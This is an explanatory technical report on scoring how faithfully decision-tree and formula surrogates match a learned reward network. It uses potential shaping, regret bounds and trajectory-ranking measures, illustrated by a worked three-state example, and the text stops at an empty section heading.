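# Measuring how faithfully a simple surrogate matches a learned reward function

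## Reward networks, their surrogates and what a match could mean

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much reward each step gives. For many tasks nobody can write that function down, so engineers train a neural network on human judgements and use its output as the reward. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks as a key component of the later training of large language models. In that setting, the network takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with no indication of which features of the response led to it.

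A surrogate is a small, readable decision tree or formula that imitates a reward network, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the network. Feeding both the same inputs and subtracting their outputs can mislead in two ways. A surrogate can differ from the network on nearly every input and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal, or it can agree on nearly every input and lead an agent to behave differently. The worked example below includes a surrogate of each kind.

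### States, returns and regret

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and lands in a next state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and a reward function R gives a number to every transition. A trajectory is a run of transitions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

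The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The regret of optimising reward B when the true measure is reward A is the best return available under A minus the return under A of a policy that is optimal for B. It depends on the environment as well as on the rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which the environment jumps to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same return and regret is zero for any two rewards.

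### How a reward network learns from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. Each task required several hundred to several thousand comparisons, and each comparison took three to five seconds.

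To turn these choices into rewards the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the sum of the network's outputs over clip A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the two clips have equal reward sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If clip A's sum is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

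The formula uses only differences in reward between clips, so the data do not determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to every output of the network, for example, does not change the difference between two clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also summed the rewards in a clip without discounting, which assumes that the human does not care when in the clip a good thing happens.

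People's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model very well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons. Preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities dominate different comparisons, and different annotators want different things, which pairwise choices alone cannot disentangle. A reward network reduces data like these to a single score. It is still a definite function, and a surrogate has to match that function, including its oddities.

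### Trees and formulas

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use the simplest kind of reward tree. Each internal node tests whether one coordinate of the state or action reaches a threshold and sends the input left or right accordingly. Each leaf has a fixed reward. The tree divides the space of states and actions into boxes, each with its own reward, so a trajectory's undiscounted return can be worked out by counting the steps it spends in each box. A reward function can also be a formula, as in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where the reward functions are small expressions made entirely of arithmetic and logical operators.

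There are two ways to produce a reward tree. The first, distillation, queries a trained reward network on many transitions and fits a tree to its outputs, without using the human labels again. The second, used by Bewley and Lecue, skips the network and fits the tree to the human comparisons themselves. *DT-PBO* (2025), which also learns trees directly from pairwise comparisons, argues for the second method on the grounds that an approximation built after the fact cannot guarantee faithfulness to the underlying model, a problem that does not arise when the tree is itself the model.

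That is a good argument for deploying trees, but it doesn't help someone who already has a network in service and wants to know what it rewards, because a tree trained separately on the same labels may have learned a different reward. This report always uses "fidelity" to mean fit to the network, whereas *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean fit to the preference data, with no network involved.

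Most work on surrogates in reinforcement learning concerns policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a surrogate as a readable substitute for an agent's policy and counts 17 works that use decision trees this way. Fidelity to a policy is easy to define. *ReShap* (2026), for example, scores its surrogates by how often they choose the same action as the original policy. Reward functions have no equally natural measure of agreement, because their outputs are real numbers on a scale that the training data only partly determine.

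### Fidelity, agreement with people, readability

For a model with numerical outputs, fidelity is usually defined as the average loss between those outputs and the surrogate's. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses this definition and notes that, awkwardly, it makes lower fidelity better. The definition does not involve the people whose judgements trained the model or the reader.

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs closely and still predict the true values much less well than the network does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those outputs (R² = 0.92). Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs. The network's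 advantage over a linear model lay in the 8% of variance that the surrogate missed. The experiment did not involve a reward network, but the same result is mathematically possible for one.

Reading a reward function can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the behaviour of policies trained on it. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained a four-leaf tree on comparisons of trajectories from CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole without running off its track. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. Reading the finished tree showed that it rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position, because in the training data the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track. Policies trained on this reward still did well from ordinary starting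 positions, so watching them would not have exposed the fault.

Suppose a reward network had learned the same fault and someone distilled it into a surrogate. A faithful surrogate would also lack the position rule. A surrogate that included the rule would agree better with what people want but describe the network less accurately, and an auditor relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network didn't have the fault.

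Making a surrogate easier to read usually makes it less faithful. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried to reproduce the marks that a language model gave to pieces of writing. Short, theory-driven linear summaries managed only moderate R² values, while a random forest, which has too many decision trees to read through, reached 0.81 to 0.95. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the trade-off as one quantity to minimise, the surrogate's unfaithfulness on a stated set of uses plus a weight times its complexity, where complexity might be tree depth or the number of rules. The set has to be stated because a surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs over which it is measured.

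### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and call it a potential. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. Over n steps the added terms sum, with discounting, to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the end term shrinks to nothing as the trajectory goes on, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) spells out, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose where it starts. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. (Where episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final states for this to hold.)

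Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies. Gleave and colleagues accordingly call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics.

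A reward function and its shaped version need not look alike. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) took a grid in which one corner square earns 1 and every other square earns 0, and shaped the reward by distance from that corner. This turned an easily read reward into a patchwork of different values across the grid.

Networks trained on human feedback may well learn shaping, since people tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as arrival. Whether the training data determine this shaping depends on what the labellers compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the ideal case of unlimited data and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the labellers compare trajectory fragments of every kind, down to single transitions,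 their choices determine the reward of every possible transition, including any shaping. If they compare only whole trajectories from the environment's starting states, shaping whose potential is equal across those states doesn't affect their choices, so the network can end up with any amount of it.

### A three-state example

In an example environment with three states, the agent can move in a single step from any state to any state, including the one it is already in. The discount factor is γ = 0.5. The table shows the reward network N's nine values, alongside those of three surrogates.

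| Move | N | F | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1→3 | 3 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 2→1 | −2 | 0 | −2/3 | −2 |
| 2→2 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| 3→1 | −4 | 0 | −8/3 | −4 |
| 3→2 | −3 | 0 | −8/3 | −3 |
| 3→3 | −1 | 1 | −8/3 | −4 |

N is "1 for entering state 3" plus shaping with Φ = (0, 2, 4), although it looks more complicated. The move 3→3, for instance, earns 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1. Shaping adds 2 on the move 1→3, but the agent can't accumulate shaping reward by leaving state 3 and coming back. The move back, 3→1, carries −4, which discounting halves to −2, so the shaping over the round trip totals zero.

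Formula F is the unshaped rule, which gives 1 if the next state is 3 and 0 otherwise. Tree T splits only on the current state, and each leaf holds the average of N's three values for that state. Tree P is larger and copies N exactly, except that it gives 3→3 the value −4. An error like that could arise if the sample used to fit P contained no 3→3 move.

We measure returns from state 1 in unshaped units, using the rule "1 for entering state 3". N gives the same totals from state 1 because Φ is 0 there. The best policy goes to state 3 and stays, for a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

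An agent that optimises F does exactly this, so F's regret is 0. An agent that optimises T stays in state 1 forever, because T gives it 4/3 a step there. It never enters state 3, so it earns 0 true reward and has a regret of 2, the whole of the achievable return. This happens because T's leaves equal 4/3 − Φ(s), which includes nothing of the goal and only the −Φ(s) half of the shaping term, and that half does not cancel without the other.

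Under P the agent moves to state 3, leaves because P heavily penalises staying, and then returns. It enters state 3 on every other step and earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The regret is 2/3, and it comes from one wrong value out of nine, the reward for staying in state 3. The best policy stays there at every step after the first.

Real reward networks are messier than N. Jenner and Gleave trained rewards on synthetic preferences in their grid, then searched for the potential that would simplify them most, but the results still looked very noisy. Those models had learned more than a simple reward plus shaping, so a surrogate of such a network needs to show the errors in the learned reward as well as remove the shaping.

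### What people use a surrogate for

Some people want to read the reward to find out what the network encourages before an agent trains on it. For them F is the best of the three surrogates, even though its values look least like the network's penalties for leaving state 3. They need the surrogate to match the network on whatever affects behaviour, and shaping is a distraction. They also need the features named in the surrogate to be the ones that change the network's output. He and colleagues test this for explanations written in plain language by editing the responses being scored. They add the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and check that the first response's reward rises and the second's falls.

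Others want to predict which of two clips or responses the network will score higher. For this, the surrogate has to order the pairs that come up as the network does, and shaping can change that order. For example, N gives the one-step clips 1→1 and 3→3 rewards of 0 and −1, so the first wins with probability 0.73 under the Bradley–Terry formula. F gives them 0 and 1, which lowers the probability to 0.27. F would induce the right behaviour but predict this comparison wrongly, because the clips start in states with different potentials.

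An explainer can predict a reward model's preferences well without explaining them correctly. For one of the reward models that He and colleagues studied, the most accurate explainer predicted the model's preference for 91.6% of pairs, but the behaviours it named passed both halves of the intervention test only 48.4% of the time.

The most demanding use is to replace the network with the surrogate, so that an agent trains on the tree or formula itself. One attraction is that a small symbolic reward is well suited to formal verification. Regret is the relevant measure for this use, and the surrogate must be right on the transitions that the new policy will visit, which may be rare in the data used to build it. P fails in this way. Gleave and colleagues designed their EPIC distance, which ignores shaping and positive rescaling, partly to put an upper bound on regret. Like most of this literature,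 they were concerned with comparing a learned reward to the true one, but their definitions and proofs hold for any two rewards, including a surrogate and its network. Their experimental findings are less certain to carry over, since a tree's errors, constant across a whole leaf, may differ greatly from those of a network trained on too little data.

Zero regret also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping does not change that policy but can change how quickly a learning algorithm reaches it. F lacks whatever help N's shaping gave. Kalra and Brown found a similar tension in their trees. Blending the values of all the leaves gave the agent a smoother signal to learn from, while using a single leaf gave a reward that a person could follow.

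## Scoring error on single transitions

The simplest way to score a surrogate is to run it and the reward network on the same transitions and average the gap between their outputs. Write N for the network's output on a transition, S for the surrogate's, and n for the number of transitions in the sample. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (N − S)².

An MSE of 4 is small if the network's outputs range over hundreds and large if they range from 0 to 3, so people usually normalise it. There is no single convention. Some take the square root and divide by the range of the outputs or by their largest absolute value. Dividing the MSE by the variance of the network's outputs gives the share of that variance which the surrogate misses, and one minus this share is R²:

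R² = 1 − Σ (N − S)² / Σ (N − mean of N)².

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always returns the network's average output. It is negative for anything worse than that. The Pearson correlation instead measures how closely the two sets of outputs follow a straight line:

ρ = Σ (N − mean of N)(S − mean of S) / √[Σ (N − mean of N)² · Σ (S − mean of S)²].

MSE and R² penalise a surrogate for having the wrong offset or scale, while correlation is unaffected by an offset or a positive rescaling. The squared correlation, ρ², is the R² that the surrogate would reach after the best linear adjustment, so a large gap between R² and ρ² means that much of the error comes from offset and scale.

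A score can safely ignore scale, because a positive rescaling of the reward never changes which policy is best. It can safely ignore a constant offset only if the task never ends, in which case adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. If episodes can end early, a constant bonus per step encourages the agent to prolong them, and a constant penalty encourages it to finish quickly. A surrogate can then have a correlation of 1 with the network and still produce different behaviour.

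### Why squared error is the default

The usual methods for building surrogates already minimise squared error. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide of a popular Python library, sets out the procedure for trees. At each node the algorithm tries every feature and threshold, and scores each candidate split by

(n_left/n) · H(left) + (n_right/n) · H(right),

where H is the mean squared deviation of the target values from their average on that side. It keeps the split with the lowest score, repeats the process on each side, and gives each finished leaf the average of its training values.

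Formulas usually come from symbolic regression, a search over mathematical expressions. A common tool is PySR, which evolves expressions by mutating and recombining them. According to *GESR* (2026), PySR minimises both complexity and prediction error, typically the MSE. It outputs a list of the most accurate formulas at each level of complexity. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes complexity as the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree. To pick one formula from the list, PySR scores each by the fall in log MSE per unit of added complexity, as *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) explains. For example, a formula that adds two nodes and cuts the MSE from 4 to 1 scores ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.69.

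Some evidence suggests that lower squared error gives better results in use. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PySR to distil learned parts of training algorithms, such as optimisers, into formulas. The formula with the lowest squared error consistently led to better reinforcement learning than the one PySR recommended. But these formulas did not imitate rewards, so potential shaping was not involved.

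With a shaped reward, minimising squared error can select the wrong tree. Suppose a tree learner may make a single split on the nine values of N in the three-state example, using the number of the current state or of the next state. The squared deviations of N from its mean add up to 38. Splitting off state 1 as the current state reduces this to 20, and so does splitting off state 3. Splitting on whether the next state is 3 only reduces it to 25.5. The learner therefore splits on the current state and reaches an R² of 0.47. An agent that optimises the resulting tree never enters state 3, for a regret of 2. The rejected split has an R² of only 0.33, but its leaves are 1 and −1.5, which is formula F multiplied by 2.5 and lowered by 1.5. Its regret is 0. (If the potential were flatter, the learner would have chosen this split.)

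### The example's scores and regrets

The table shows how the three surrogates score against N, with all nine transitions weighted equally. The regrets are the ones calculated earlier, starting from state 1 with γ = 0.5.

| Surrogate | MSE | R² | Correlation | Largest error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4.33 | −0.03 | 0.57 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 1.56 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.67 | 2 |
| P | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.67 |

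F scores worst of the three surrogates on every measure of error, but it is the only one that is safe to optimise. Its R² is slightly lower than that of a surrogate that returns −2/3 for every transition. T explains almost two thirds of the variance, but optimising it loses all of the achievable return.

Most of the variance in N comes from shaping. Of the total variance of 38, the shaping term alone accounts for 30, the reward for entering state 3 accounts for 2, and the correlation between them accounts for the other 6. A surrogate can therefore get a high R² just by reproducing the shaping, and F loses nearly all of that R².

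### The scale argument

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues in general against using squared distance to compare a learned reward with the true one. The argument is purely mathematical, so it also applies to comparing a surrogate with its network. For positive c, the rewards R and cR rank all policies identically, but the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. Conversely, for positive ε, the rewards εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders (unless R is constant), but the distance between them approaches zero as ε does.

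In the example, the MSE between N and 10N is 378, even though they have the same optimal policies. The MSE between 0.01N and −0.01N is about 0.002, but an agent trained on −0.01N would avoid state 3 forever.

Normalising the error, as R² does, solves part of this problem. If the network is 0.01N and the surrogate is −0.01N, R² is −3.4, which clearly shows that the surrogate is a poor copy. But if the network is N and the surrogate is 10N, R² is −88.5, even though the difference in scale is harmless. Correlation scores both cases correctly, giving −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

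Neither of them accounts for shaping. Suppose a formula copies N's shaping exactly but replaces the reward of 1 for entering state 3 with a penalty of 0.1. It is wrong by 1.1 on three of the nine transitions and right on the rest. Its R² is 0.90 and its correlation is 0.97, both better than P's, but an agent that optimises it never enters state 3 and has a regret of 2.

### What a limit on the largest error guarantees

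Pointwise error does give a guarantee if it is small on every transition. Suppose the surrogate is never more than ε away from the network. Take any policy and compare its expected return under the two rewards, V_N and V_S. The first step contributes a difference of at most ε, the second at most γε, and so on, so

|V_N − V_S| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

This is the reward half of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model of an environment affect predicted returns. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve the other half, which concerns errors in the dynamics. That half does not apply here because replacing the network with a surrogate does not change the environment's dynamics.

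Now let π be the best policy under the network and σ the best policy under the surrogate. Then

V_N(π) ≤ V_S(π) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ V_S(σ) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ V_N(σ) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference in returns, and the middle step holds because σ is optimal for the surrogate. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) state the same bound in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations and compared with the true reward. The derivation uses only the largest gap between the two rewards, so the bound also holds for a surrogate.

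The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose an agent must choose once between two loops and stay there, and the network's reward is 2ε higher per step on the first. A surrogate that is ε too low on the first loop and ε too high on the second scores them equally. An agent that picks the second gets 2ε less reward at every step, a total discounted loss of exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 the bound is 200ε, but returns are also large when γ is close to 1. If the network's outputs span a range w, the returns of two policies can differ by up to w/(1 − γ), and the bound is 2ε/w times that maximum difference. If the surrogate's error never exceeds 5% of the range, the loss is therefore at most 10% of the largest possible difference in return, whatever the discount factor. For a language model whose whole response receives a single score, there are no later steps and the bound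 is 2ε.

Shaping weakens the guarantee considerably, because it widens the range of the outputs without changing the largest possible regret. In the example the bound is 4ε and no policy can have a regret above 2, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5. The largest errors of F, T and P are 4, 1.67 and 3, which give bounds of 16, 6.7 and 12. Although the bound can certify a surrogate, a high value doesn't show that the surrogate is bad, since F has the highest bound of the three and no regret.

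### Why an average gives no such guarantee

A policy visits transitions in different proportions from the test sample, and it may repeat one of them forever. If the MSE over n equally weighted transitions is M, the error on a single transition can be as large as √(nM), which grows with n when M is fixed.

Surrogate P shows this if the environment grows. Add 97 states with no unshaped reward to the example, and again allow moves from any state to any state, for a total of 10,000 transitions. Suppose P still matches the network exactly except on 3→3, where it is 3 too low. The MSE falls from 1 to 0.0009, and if the network's variance stays about the same, R² rises to 0.9998. The agent still leaves state 3 after every visit, and its regret is still 2/3.

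Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't help. As Skalse and colleagues point out, test accuracy covers only the distribution the test set came from, and optimising a reward changes that distribution. The direction of the error also matters. In the derivation above, the first step can fail only if the surrogate is too low on transitions that the network's best policy uses, and the last only if it is too high on transitions that the agent's new policy uses. An underestimate is harmless where no good policy goes, but an overestimate can lead an agent somewhere the network's best policy would never go.

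### Evidence from distilled policies

For distilled policies, the pointwise score is action agreement. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that a tree with 100 leaves matched the original network's top action in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for a random forest with about 190,000 nodes. The tree's agreement rose to 99.9% when a match within the top three actions counted. These percentages don't measure how much harm the mismatches did.

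In *ReShap*, a distilled tree for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, agreed with one of the original policies on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed on 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the original's return. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable for finding a good controller but odd for testing fidelity, since a surrogate that earns twice the original's return is clearly behaving differently.

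Tan and colleagues found the same distinction outside reinforcement learning. They took a network that predicts a chaotic system and replaced part of it with formulas that imitated it. The original network predicted best on the trajectory used for training, but the formulas did substantially better than the network when averaged over 200 new trajectories.

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores for trees of different depths distilled from network policies. One was action agreement, and the other was a normalised squared error comparing the returns that tree and network achieved from a grid of starting states. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, agreement predicted performance better. With ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth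 7 or more matched or slightly beat the network, while the squared-error score got slightly worse. On CartPole, neither score tracked performance clearly. The researchers suggest that many of the states they tested rarely come up in play.

None of these experiments involved a reward surrogate, but they show that a pointwise score can rank surrogates in a different order than their performance would, even when shaping is not an issue.

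### Errors inside the leaves of a tree

If the network's outputs in a leaf range from a to b, the largest error is at least (b − a)/2, whatever value the leaf predicts. Predicting the average minimises squared error but can make the largest error much greater than this minimum. For example, if the network outputs 0 on 99 transitions in a leaf and 10 on one, the average is 0.1, which gives an MSE of 0.99 and a largest error of 9.9. Predicting 5 instead would reduce the largest error to 5 but raise the MSE to 25.

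Constant leaves also erase differences, which is why T gives an agent in state 1 no reason to move to state 3.

A tree can also have a high R² despite large errors in rare leaves. The MSE of the whole tree is the sum of the leaves' MSEs, each weighted by its share of the sample. A leaf that holds 0.1% of the transitions and is wrong by 10 adds only 0.1 to the total. If the network's variance is 4, that lowers R² by 0.025, so a tree could have an R² of 0.97 and a leaf that is wrong by five standard deviations. Leaves like this are easy to produce, because the default minimum leaf size in scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeRegressor* is a single training example. A leaf with one example has a training error of zero, whatever the network outputs elsewhere in that leaf's box.

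More data can improve the tree's estimate at a leaf that few transitions reach, and the reward network can label as many new transitions as needed. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) take this approach in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Before splitting a leaf, their algorithm draws new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it and labels them with the original model. For a controller that swings up a pendulum, this reduced the MSE between tree and controller to 0.56, from 1.66 with the standard algorithm. For a neural network that predicts students' grades, the MSE fell from 5.10 to 4.27. The method still needs a distribution from which to draw the new inputs.

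Anyone who publishes a tree surrogate should therefore report the overall R² along with each leaf's number of held-out transitions, root mean squared error, and largest overestimate and underestimate. If P is a tree with one leaf per transition, this list would show eight leaves with no error and one that is 3 too low, so a reader could find the fault immediately. A formula has no leaves, but fitting a small tree to its errors divides the inputs into regions that can be listed in the same way.

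The largest error in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If 3,000 independently drawn held-out transitions contain no error above ε, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of transitions from the same distribution exceed it. The regret bound requires that no transition the agent could reach has an error above ε.

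## Scoring agreement on which trajectory is better

Agents and human labellers both respond to the total reward along a trajectory. A tester can therefore score a surrogate by totalling the network's rewards and the surrogate's rewards along each of two trajectories, then checking whether both give the same trajectory the higher total. Tree T, which has a fairly high R² but the maximum regret, does badly on such scores as long as all the trajectories start in the same state.

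### From counting pairs to correlating returns

The simplest score is the share of trajectory pairs that the network and the surrogate put in the same order. One minus this share is the 0–1 loss. The loss does not depend on the size of the difference in return, so reversing two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.01 under the network counts as much as reversing two whose returns differ by 100.

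Predicted preference probabilities take size into account. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the first trajectory wins, calculated from the network's returns, and q the same probability calculated from the surrogate's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting the network's choices with q instead of p, so it is zero when p = q. It depends on the surrogate's scale. If the network's rewards for two trajectories differ by 1, then p = 0.73. A surrogate equal to ten times the network's reward separates them by 10 and gives q = 0.99995, for a divergence of 2.1. A surrogate that rates the two trajectories equally gives q = 0.5, for a divergence of only 0.11. Anyone who cares only about behaviour should therefore first rescale the surrogate to fit the network's probabilities.

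Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation, ignores scale. Let C be the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the surrogate and Y the number tied only under the network. Then

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + X)(C + D + Y)].

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Pairs tied under both rewards drop out.

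Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 2025) apply this formula to preferences between trajectories and call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They designed it to compare a person's preferences with those implied by a reward function and a discount factor. They note that it can also compare two reward functions, so it applies unchanged to a surrogate and its network.

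The coefficient can also rank probability distributions over trajectories by their expected return, which reveals differences that don't show up when ranking single trajectories. In an example from the same paper, a car earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is better than parking. If a surrogate gave the crash −100 instead, it would still rank the three outcomes correctly, for a tau-b of 1, but the expected return of driving would fall to −1, which is worse than parking. Where outcomes are partly random, a test should also compare policies by their average return over many runs.

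Gleave and colleagues used another score, Episode Return Correlation, as a baseline for their EPIC distance. It converts the Pearson correlation ρ between the two rewards' returns over a set of trajectories into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Like tau-b, it doesn't change when the returns are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one, but it gives more weight to large differences than to small ones.

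### Counting ties

A small tree often gives two trajectories exactly the same return, which a network rarely does. The reward trees in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) have one reward per leaf, so an undiscounted return depends only on how many steps fall in each leaf. With two leaves, a ten-step trajectory has at most 11 possible returns.

Suppose the network has no ties, and a tree ties 36% of the pairs and orders the rest correctly. The tree's agreement is 100% if ties are left out, 82% if each counts as half right, and 64% if each counts as an error. Its tau-b is 0.8, because the formula here reduces to √(1 − t), where t is the fraction of pairs the tree ties. An older version, tau-a, divides C − D by the total number of pairs and gives 0.64.

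Leaving ties out of the score is the most misleading choice, because a tree that ranks one pair correctly and ties all the rest would score 100%. Testers should report the number of ties with whichever score they use. It is also best to treat returns within a small tolerance as tied, since rounding errors can otherwise put equal returns in an arbitrary order.

### Nine two-step trajectories

In the three-state example, there are nine two-step trajectories from state 1. With γ = 0.5 their returns are as follows.

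| Trajectory | N | F | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1→1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1→1→2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1→1→3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1→2→1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1→2→2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1→2→3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1→3→1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1→3→2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1→3→3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Nine trajectories make 36 pairs, and N rates both trajectories equally in five of them. The next table compares each surrogate with N. The divergence is an average over all 36 pairs, and the regrets are those calculated earlier for an agent that keeps going indefinitely.

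| Surrogate | Same order, of pairs untied under both | Tied only under surrogate | Tied only under N | tau-b | Mean KL divergence | Correlation of returns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 24 of 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0 |
| T | 5 of 22 | 9 | 5 | −0.41 | 0.445 | −0.52 | 2 |
| P | 27 of 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

T ranks last on every score, which is a clear improvement on R². The order of F and P depends on the score. F has higher agreement when ties are excluded, at 92% to 90%. If a tie under the surrogate counts as an error whenever N separates the pair, P is ahead, with 27 of 31 (87%) to F's 24 of 31 (77%). P is also better on tau-b, while F is better on divergence and correlation.

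The size of the errors explains much of this. The two pairs that F reverses differ by only 0.5 under N, while the three that P reverses differ by 1. All three of P's reversals involve 1→3→3, the best trajectory under N, which P places below three others. Tau-b gives these pairs no extra weight, even though they lead an agent that optimises P to choose a worse trajectory.

### Why F falls short of 1

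F's regret is 0, so a score that measures behaviour should be perfect for F. These scores are imperfect because shaping changes the return over n steps by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). All nine trajectories start in state 1, where Φ is 0, so each return is higher under N than under F by 0.25Φ(s₂). This difference is 0 for trajectories that end in state 1, 0.5 for those that end in state 2 and 1 for those that end in state 3. As a result, 1→1→3 ranks above 1→3→1 under N, the reverse of their order under F.

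Comparing only trajectories with the same end state removes the problem and leaves nine of the 36 pairs. On these pairs, F has a tau-b of 1, P falls to 0.33 and T falls to −0.82. This order matches the order of their regrets.

Longer trajectories also help, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, only 3% of the difference in end potentials remains after five steps. With γ = 0.99, 61% remains after 50 steps, 13% after 200 and 0.7% after 500. The returns must use the same discount factor as the shaping. If the returns are undiscounted but the shaping uses γ below 1, the potentials of intermediate states don't cancel either.

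Muslimani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their coefficient. With infinite trajectories, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if they have the same start-state distribution. If their start-state distributions differ, some potential function reverses the order.

### Random start states

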